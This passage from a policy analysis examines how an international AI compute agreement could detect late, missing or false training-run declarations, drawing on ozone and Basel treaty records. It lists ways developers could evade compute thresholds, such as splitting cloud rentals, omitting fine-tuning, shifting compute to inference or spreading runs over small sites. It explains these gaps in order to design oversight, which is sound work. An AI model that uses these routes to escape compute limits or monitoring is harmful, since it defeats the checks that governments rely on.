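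Better records reduce the uncertainty but do not remove it. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on a group of language models, applies the EU hardware formula stage by stage. The developer measured utilisation in some of its runs and used the results to estimate the total for its large model. An outside inspector would find this harder. Predicting the best utilisation a particular cluster could achieve on a particular task is an unsolved research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

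This uncertainty matters more if crossing the threshold is banned than if it only creates a duty to report. A developer near a reporting threshold can file anyway with little downside, but under a ban, the choice between 30 and 40 per cent determines whether the developer has committed a substantive breach.

### How the declarations could fail

The five classes of reporting failure in the environmental record apply to AI too, but some would be harder to detect.

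A declaration is late if, for example, a developer reports a run only after it has ended. In the example above, at 30 per cent utilisation, the run would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on its tenth day. The notification would be due by about day 24, or earlier if the developer knew from the start how large the run would be. A notice on day 90 would be more than two months late. Under the MIRI draft, it would also defeat the purpose of the declaration, because the trained model would already exist and inspectors could no longer refuse permission. Late ozone data do less damage, since governments report past consumption in any case.

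A missing chip register would be easy to spot, because the MIRI draft requires one from every state by a fixed date. A missing notice about a training run would be harder to spot, because the duty arises only when someone crosses the threshold. If a developer sends nothing, the authority cannot tell whether the developer had no large runs or failed to report one. The Commission can designate a model that nobody has notified, but only if it learns of the model another way, which is harder when a company uses the model only internally. An AI committee's caseload would therefore probably contain many late registers and few unreported runs, even if unreported runs were common.

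A declaration could be incomplete because it omits leased hardware. Suppose the developer in the example owns 30,000 of its chips and rents the other 10,000 from a cloud company abroad, but lists only the chips it owns. At 40 per cent utilisation, leaving out the rented cluster reduces the calculated total from 1.24 × 10^26 FLOP to 9.3 × 10^25, just under the limit. The developer and the cloud company may each have assumed that the other would report the cluster.

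The proposals assign this duty differently. Under the MIRI draft, the state where the chips are located must put them on its register. Under Baker and colleagues' approach, the cloud company would declare that it owns the cluster and the developer would declare how it used it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests checking only cloud customers that use more than a set number of chip-hours in a quarter. If that number were 5 million, the developer could rent 2,000 chips from each of five companies and stay below it at each.

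Double counting makes a declaration inaccurate. A cloud company might own 10,000 chips in a data centre that another firm runs. If both firms list the chips, the national total is 10,000 too high. Zambia made a similar mistake with its refrigerants. A chip register that lists serial numbers would reveal the duplicates, but a total alone would not. The total could even be correct if the state had also left out 10,000 other chips.

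A compute total can be inaccurate because the developer leaves out fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main run. The EU guidelines count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data toward the total, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. If the developer in the example reports 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP for the main run but omits 10^25 for fine-tuning, the true total is 1.03 × 10^26, which is over the limit. If the form had a separate line for fine-tuning and the developer left it blank, the declaration would be incomplete rather than inaccurate, and the omission would be easier to see.

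Developers can also honestly disagree about what belongs in the total. During one type of training, the developers in *Thomson* used 32 additional chips only to run a model that scored the answers, and counted them as a separate block of hardware. Another developer might leave such chips out because they did not adjust the weights of the model being trained.

Finally, a state may have a defective national system for collecting the information. The MIRI draft makes governments responsible for all large clusters in their territory, most of which will belong to companies. A government would need legal powers to demand reports from these companies and staff who can compare the reports with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI that show how much work this could involve. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the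 companies that own them, but it identified the facilities for only 15 per cent of the chips. It looked only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more. Even so, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A state could submit its register on time and reviewers could still doubt the system behind the figures, as they did in Greece.

### When the threshold changes

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Compute also becomes a worse guide as methods improve, because developers can get the same performance from fewer operations.

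A developer can also shift computation from training to inference, the stage at which people use the trained model. For example, the model can produce many answers and choose the best, or reason at greater length. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough computation at inference. Neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one includes inference, so a developer could build such a model without having to submit a notification. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers, could have a similar effect.

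Researchers disagree on which way thresholds should move. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that they must fall as dangerous capabilities come to require less compute, although smaller facilities are much harder to find. Baker and colleagues define "large-scale" so that it keeps pace with the most advanced AI development, and they suggest that a practical threshold could already be hundreds of thousands of chips. They doubt that any agreement could indefinitely stop a capability from spreading, but they think verification would give governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before others can build similar systems.

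The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either of the council's initial members, the United States and China, can block approval. A reporting duty could therefore last only a month and apply only to developers that started runs during that month.

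If an agreement lowers its threshold, its parties also have to decide whether the new rule covers earlier runs. Suppose the threshold falls from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. A developer that completed a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP the year before had no duty to declare it and may not have kept records of utilisation. If the new rule covers old runs, the developer will have to reconstruct how much compute it used, as many countries had to do for their past use of HFCs, and even an honest estimate may be wrong.

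If an agreement changes what counts towards the total, for example by including synthetic data, older declarations that left it out become too low by the new standard, although they were correct when developers filed them. Comparing them with newer declarations would exaggerate the growth in compute. An authority could ask for revised figures, but it would then have to decide whether each revision corrects an error or only applies the new rule.

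The MIRI draft avoids most of this work by not requiring declarations of past training. It estimates that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 FLOP limit by mid-2025. The draft allows these models to remain in use but bans any further training on them above 10^23 FLOP. A developer that had secretly trained a new model above the limit would therefore have a strong reason to claim that it was older than the agreement. The EU also treats older models differently, with a transition period for those that were on the market before its duties began.

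The definition of a cluster could also change. Scher and colleagues say that the threshold might have to fall from 16 H100s to eight. A university with 12 H100s would then have a reportable cluster without having bought or moved anything, and its government's latest register would be incomplete until the next update.

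## How should an AI compliance body treat missing and flawed declarations?

An AI compliance body should open a case automatically whenever a declaration is late, but it should not rely on lateness to find cheats. Most declarants that miss a deadline will probably be disorganised, and a careful cheat will file on time. The body therefore needs separate procedures for paperwork failures and suspected concealment, as well as evidence that does not come from the declarants.

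### How much a missing declaration reveals

Suppose 100 declarants must file by the same date, and five of them are concealing a banned training run. Suppose also that concealers miss the deadline 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because a false account takes longer to prepare, and that honest declarants miss it 20 per cent of the time. On average, three concealers and 19 honest declarants will be late, so three of the 22 missing declarations (14 per cent) will be from concealers.

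These numbers are invented. In reality, one of the seven parties that sent the Montreal secretariat their 2023 data late, North Korea, had exceeded its targets. That also happens to be 14 per cent, but seven cases are far too few for an estimate.

Now suppose that training and better forms cut the share of honest declarants who miss the deadline to 5 per cent. On average, 4.75 of them will miss it, and the three concealers will account for about 39 per cent of the missing declarations. If the body can carry out eight inspections and uses them all on missing declarations, it will find about one concealer without the training and better forms, and usually all three with them.

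Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

odds that a missing declaration hides a breach = (concealers ÷ honest declarants) × (concealers' lateness ÷ honest lateness)

In the example, the odds are 5/95 × 60/20, or 3 to 19. If only 5 per cent of honest parties were late, the odds would rise to 12 to 19. A missing declaration is therefore useful evidence only to the extent that concealers are late more often than everyone else.

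The other two concealers file on time, so they go undetected however much help the honest declarants get. The body would have to find them among 78 on-time declarations before that help and about 92 after it.

The example assumes that help changes only honest behaviour, that an inspection always exposes a concealer, and that concealers do not react to the rules. The last assumption is the least realistic, so the table varies how often concealers miss the deadline:

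| Concealers' lateness | Missing declarations that hide a breach, honest lateness 20% | The same, honest lateness 5% | Concealers who file on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 of 22 (14%) | 3 of 7.75 (39%) | 2 |
| 20% | 1 of 20 (5%) | 1 of 5.75 (17%) | 4 |
| 5% | 0.25 of 19.25 (1%) | 0.25 of 5 (5%) | 4.75 |

In the bottom row, where concealers are exactly as punctual as honest declarants, 5 per cent of missing declarations hide a breach. This is the same share as among all declarants, so lateness does not help to identify concealers. If a body announces that it will inspect everyone who misses a deadline, concealers will tend to become more punctual, because filing a false declaration on time becomes the easiest way to avoid an inspection. The body would therefore also need to check some punctual declarants at random. With the original figures, eight such checks would find a concealer only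 about one time in five.

### Automatic triggers

The environmental record supports opening a case without a vote or a complaint. The Kyoto Protocol's facilitative branch could not reach a majority either for or against proceeding with cases about thirteen late reports. Under the Paris Agreement, the compliance committee can open a case without one government accusing another, and it opened 208 at one meeting. The secretariat of an AI compliance body could write to a declarant the day after a missed deadline and offer help in the same letter.

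This works for chip registers, which have fixed dates, but not for training runs, because the duty to report arises only when someone crosses the threshold. A "nil return" would solve part of the problem. Every large developer would file on set dates, either listing its runs or stating that it had none above the threshold. A developer with a secret run would then have to sign a false statement, which would be easier to punish later than silence. The Montreal parties made a similar change when they asked governments to enter a zero instead of leaving a cell blank.

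The main argument against automatic triggers is that they create a lot of trivial work. If 100 parties each update a chip register four times a year and are late 20 per cent of the time, the secretariat will open 80 cases a year over registers alone. These could crowd out harder questions, as the long debate about data did at the Montreal committee's meeting of July 1994. The secretariat could limit this by sending standard letters and passing on only the cases still open after, say, 30 days.

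An AI compliance body might also judge compliance by whether paperwork is prompt and complete, as the Basel committee does in its scores. An automatic trigger should therefore be one of several ways to start a case, or cases about reporting will fill the caseload as they did at Basel.

### A standing committee and a secretariat

Someone has to write to declarants, compare their figures and keep track of what they said in earlier years. Governments have so far relied on much looser arrangements. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in November that an emergency mechanism for AI incidents, which American and Chinese officials had discussed in September, was not yet working. Communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials, who are unlikely to follow up on late chip registers themselves.

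The Montreal committee works too slowly for an AI compliance body to copy it exactly. It meets twice a year and gives parties three months to reply, while the training run in the earlier example lasted 90 days. An AI secretariat would need the power to question a declarant within days, and a few committee members would have to be available at short notice. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go further by letting its technical body order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying behaviour in a model during training.

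The secretariat would also need money and expertise, which even national testing bodies can lack. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the annual budget of the main American federal agency for testing AI at $15 million, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in the previous year, and British developers released one. In China, several ministries and regulators share the work, and no central body specialises in AI safety. Parties reporting under the environmental treaties often lacked capacity, but with AI the shortage may be greater among those who check the declarations than among those who submit them.

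A central body has disadvantages too. Its records would show where the world's large computing clusters are, making it an obvious target for spies. Baker and colleagues think declarants may trust a neutral third party more than a rival government, but they warn that it would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. They note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

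Scher and colleagues try to get both advantages by having a technical body collect the declarations and pass everything to the United States and China, which also run their own verification programmes. This gives the two strongest intelligence services the material they need, but other parties would have to accept that both countries could see all their declarations.

### Corrections backed by evidence

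Honest declarants will make mistakes, as Zambia did, so they need a way to correct them. But declarants can also use corrections to escape a limit, so the body should ask for reasons and documents, as the Montreal committee does.

For a training run, the equivalent documents would be records of chip counts, start and end times, and utilisation. The body should examine most closely any corrections that bring a declarant back under a limit, and should have someone other than the declarant check them, as the Montreal secretariat did for Belize.

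Corrections that raise a declared total deserve gentler treatment. A developer that discovers it left out a rented cluster may be the only one who knows, and it has little reason to admit the error if doing so brings the same penalty as being caught. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party that discovers a run above the limit must report it and stop the run, and may resume only with the technical body's approval. A reduced penalty for prompt admissions would make that duty easier to accept, although a cheat who expects to be exposed could exploit it.

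Demanding evidence favours declarants with good archives. Mali and Somalia struggled to document their refrigerant imports, but their figures were not necessarily false. A university that bought chips second-hand might have the same problem. An agreement could reduce this problem by specifying from the start which records declarants should keep. Storage costs are a weak objection to demanding evidence, at least for one kind of record. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data a deployed model processes would add about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of processing it.

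A more serious weakness is that the records belong to the declarant, which could forge them. Inspectors could rerun random segments of the training on hardware they trust and compare the results. However, Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest declarant might be able to fake results it never computed, so the method would need more testing.

### Help for declarants that lack capacity

Help with AI declarations should include funding for permanent staff and shared software as well as a first inventory of chips. Otherwise countries may submit one good report and no later ones, a problem the Montreal committee faced in the 1990s. Help also has to start early, since Bhutan did not report on time until six years after the Basel committee approved its funding.

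The worked example gives another reason to pay for help with filing: declarations that are still overdue after that help are more suspicious. This only works if those who are concealing something keep filing late. If they use the help to file on time, the body will have paid to make their false declarations look more credible.

Governments can also use offers of help as a permanent excuse for failing to report. Togo's case was still open after twelve years before the Basel committee. An AI body could offer help in its first letter but stop accepting lack of capacity as an excuse after a fixed number of missed deadlines, except in cases such as war. It should give financial help to governments with small offices and scattered chips, since large developers can pay for their own record-keeping.

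Some of this work could begin before an agreement exists. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that near-term research and government policy can lower both the cost and the security risks of later verification.

### Evidence from outside the declarations

Some officials doubt that any of this could work between rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued in September 2026 that it would be impossible to verify whether China honoured an AI commitment: "We don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). The verification studies reach more optimistic conclusions, but they support his view for small or well-hidden sites.

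Most of them start with hardware because, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), training the most advanced models requires enormous computing power, and computing on that scale is detectable. To test whether a declaration is complete, inspectors can look for chips the declarant did not list, the electricity those chips use, and people who know about them.

Records of AI chip sales are available now and cover much of the world's stock. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million leading AI chips to a company, but it attributed about 1.1 million of them to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly one million unaccounted for. They use that number as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster. But a sales record identifies only the buyer, who may have put the chips anywhere.

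Tracking chips from the factory would close that gap for new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that this appears more effective than searching for undeclared data centres. Countries would report where their chips are, and inspectors would visit to check that a random sample was present. The sample can be small. For example, if a site declares 10,000 chips but has secretly moved 500 of them elsewhere, a random check of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, because the chance that all 60 are present is about 0.95^60, or 0.05.

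The supply chain makes such tracking feasible. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-speed memory those chips need. If inspectors followed every new chip, they would have to search for hidden chips only when a country joined. The millions of chips already sold would still be hard to account for.

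A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock. Electricity companies can see such a load, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also use power steadily, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of at least that size worldwide. A site with 100 chips draws no more than many ordinary businesses. Getting power records also requires the local utility's cooperation, which a government hiding a cluster could block.

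Satellites can observe sites without permission and identify large data centres by their cooling equipment, which is unusual on a building of that size. One image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every site below that. The cooling units for 1,000 chips resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt limit rests on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But the limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that with active concealment, even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out.

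Power meters inside declared data centres could reveal that chips had done more work than the declarant reported. Baker and colleagues describe this method as promising but unfinished, since nobody can yet infer a chip's workload from outside with much precision. Keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of devices.

**Inspections.** Inspectors already know how to count equipment and check serial numbers, but they have difficulty knowing which building to visit when a site is undeclared. Baker and colleagues therefore treat inspections of undeclared sites as a supplement to other methods. These inspections would become less useful if developers learned to spread a training run over many small sites.

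Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes the most ready for use because they need no new technology. How well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini listed 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a secret run, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for 20 people. The true chances could be lower because colleagues influence one another, and fewer people may be needed for a run as AI systems do more of the work.

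Scher and colleagues would forbid retaliation, cancel any secrecy contract that prevents reporting, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These protections matter most when the government is hiding a training run, but they are also hardest to deliver then, because the whistleblower must first get out of the country.

### A separate route for suspected concealment

The CFC-11 case showed why an AI body needs a process that starts from outside evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* similarly sorts its 28 verification methods by target, separating those for covert projects from those for declared organisations and declared chips.

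The evidence will often be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest gradually harsher responses. The body would first ask for clarification and then investigate the site or organisation more closely. If doubts remained, it could use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case it could demand that the declarant switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation, although that could be very expensive for an innocent declarant.

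Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that lets any party request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site. Once the treaty's Executive Council approves the request, the host government must grant access within 24 hours, and officials may meanwhile watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. A country can face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

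The weak point is that the Executive Council must approve every inspection by consensus, and the United States and China both sit on it. As the draft stands, either could block an inspection of its own data centres. Excluding the suspected party from the decision would solve this. The Montreal committee offers a modest precedent, since its members do not help draft outcomes about their own countries. But a major power might refuse to join on those terms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests.

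There are good arguments against having a separate route. A government could invent suspicions to get inside a rival's data centre, which is presumably why the draft limits inspections and lets the host reject inspectors. Moving a case onto this route would also amount to a public accusation, and governments have avoided accusing each other under environmental treaties, so the secretariat could keep difficult cases on the paperwork route indefinitely.

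Fixed criteria would reduce that temptation. For example, a case could move automatically if undeclared chips turned up, or if power records contradicted a declared workload. The staff who offer help should also be different from those who investigate. A government may hesitate to admit that its register is a mess if the adviser it tells is also gathering evidence against it.

### What should silence mean?

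A body could treat a missing declaration as a paperwork default, as grounds for an inspection or as a presumed breach.

Treating a missing declaration as a paperwork default fits the worked example, in which 19 of 22 late declarants are honest. It takes few resources and does not drive parties away. But if admitting a banned run brings a heavy penalty and failing to file brings only a reminder, anyone with a banned run to hide will choose not to file. The Paris committee took 17 months to decide to name parties that had neither filed nor replied, long enough for a developer to finish several training runs.

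Treating silence as a presumed breach removes this advantage. The declarant knows how its chips have been used and can clear its name by filing, while an inspector would have to search for the same information. Baker and colleagues note that the nuclear non-proliferation system can treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a substantive violation, and that an AI agreement could also make refusal itself a procedural violation. Scher and colleagues place the burden on the declarant more practically. Their technical body can refuse a training run if its staff don't get enough access to the data. If it cannot verify how chips are being used, the owner must switch them off.

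The objection is that the presumption would be unfair because it would usually be wrong. In the example, it would condemn 19 honest declarants to catch three concealers. Even after help had reduced honest lateness, about six in ten of those presumed guilty would be innocent. The mistakes would fall mostly on declarants with weak offices. A chance to rebut the presumption would protect anyone who was merely late, but not a government that had lost its records in a war.

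One objection is that a declarant may stay silent for an honest reason, to protect confidential information. A register could reveal the location of a military cluster, and the draft by Scher and colleagues requires reports on training runs to include all the code and data. The draft restricts copying and forbids inspectors from taking storage devices away, but the technical body still shares what it learns with the United States and China.

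Governments already get some of this information from their own companies. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explained that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public. Letting a foreign inspector see the same material would be a much larger step. No independent evaluator has a continuing right to be present during training.

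Secure hardware could narrow the disagreement by testing sensitive code and releasing only a yes or no answer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, says this is already possible on a limited scale for low-sensitivity computations. Highly sensitive ones would need serious investment in data centre security, and a large-scale system may take a few years of intense effort. Until then, presuming a breach would force some declarants either to expose their secrets or accept a false finding.

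The best compromise is to treat a missing declaration more seriously the longer it is overdue. For the first 30 days, it would count as a paperwork lapse, and the secretariat would offer help. After that, it would be grounds for an inspection. Only a refusal to admit inspectors would create a presumption of breach, because refusal is deliberate and lateness often isn't. The presumption could apply sooner for chip locations than for training code, which is more sensitive.

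This gives time to a developer that is hiding something. Thirty days is a third of the 90-day run in the earlier example, and arranging the inspection would take longer. For large training runs, the agreement could require approval before the start, as Scher and colleagues propose, so that silence means the run may not begin. Finding a developer that ignored the ban would still require other means.

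### Where the comparison with environmental treaties fails

Incapacity is a much weaker excuse for frontier AI developers. The example run used 40,000 chips. That many H100s would cost about $1.25 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, and a company with that much hardware can afford staff to prepare a declaration. A late declaration doesn't prove that the developer is hiding something, since slow legal review or internal disputes could also delay it, but the body would have less reason to wait.

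Caseload statistics would also be less informative for an AI compliance body. With ten frontier developers, one late declaration changes the reporting rate by ten percentage points. If each developer independently had a 20 per cent chance of concealing a run in a given year, there would still be an 11 per cent chance that none did, so a year without concealment would be weak evidence about the risk in the next one. A committee with so few declarants should study each case closely and put little weight on percentages.

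The environmental record is a better guide for chip holdings, which are spread more widely. Many of the universities and ordinary companies on a register like the one Scher and colleagues propose would make the same kinds of mistakes the ozone offices made. An agreement could reasonably treat a university's late register leniently and a frontier developer's unreported run strictly.

The body could not wait as long as the Montreal parties, who suspended North Korea's trade four years after its first overrun. According to the United Nations, the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade. If that continued, the largest runs would grow 256-fold in four years, and a committee that took that long would be ruling on a model trained with less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the largest runs by then. Excess refrigerant does its damage gradually,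 and a country can cut its consumption the following year, but a finished model can be copied, and reducing later training would not undo that.

A training run also leaves nothing like CFC-11 in the air for a distant station to measure. Its heat and power use are local, and they end with the run. The nuclear comparison is closer, because inspectors could visit a known site and look for traces, as they did in North Korea in 1992. But inspectors can tell from plutonium itself when someone separated it, whereas a developer can delete its logs and use the same chips for something legal the next day.
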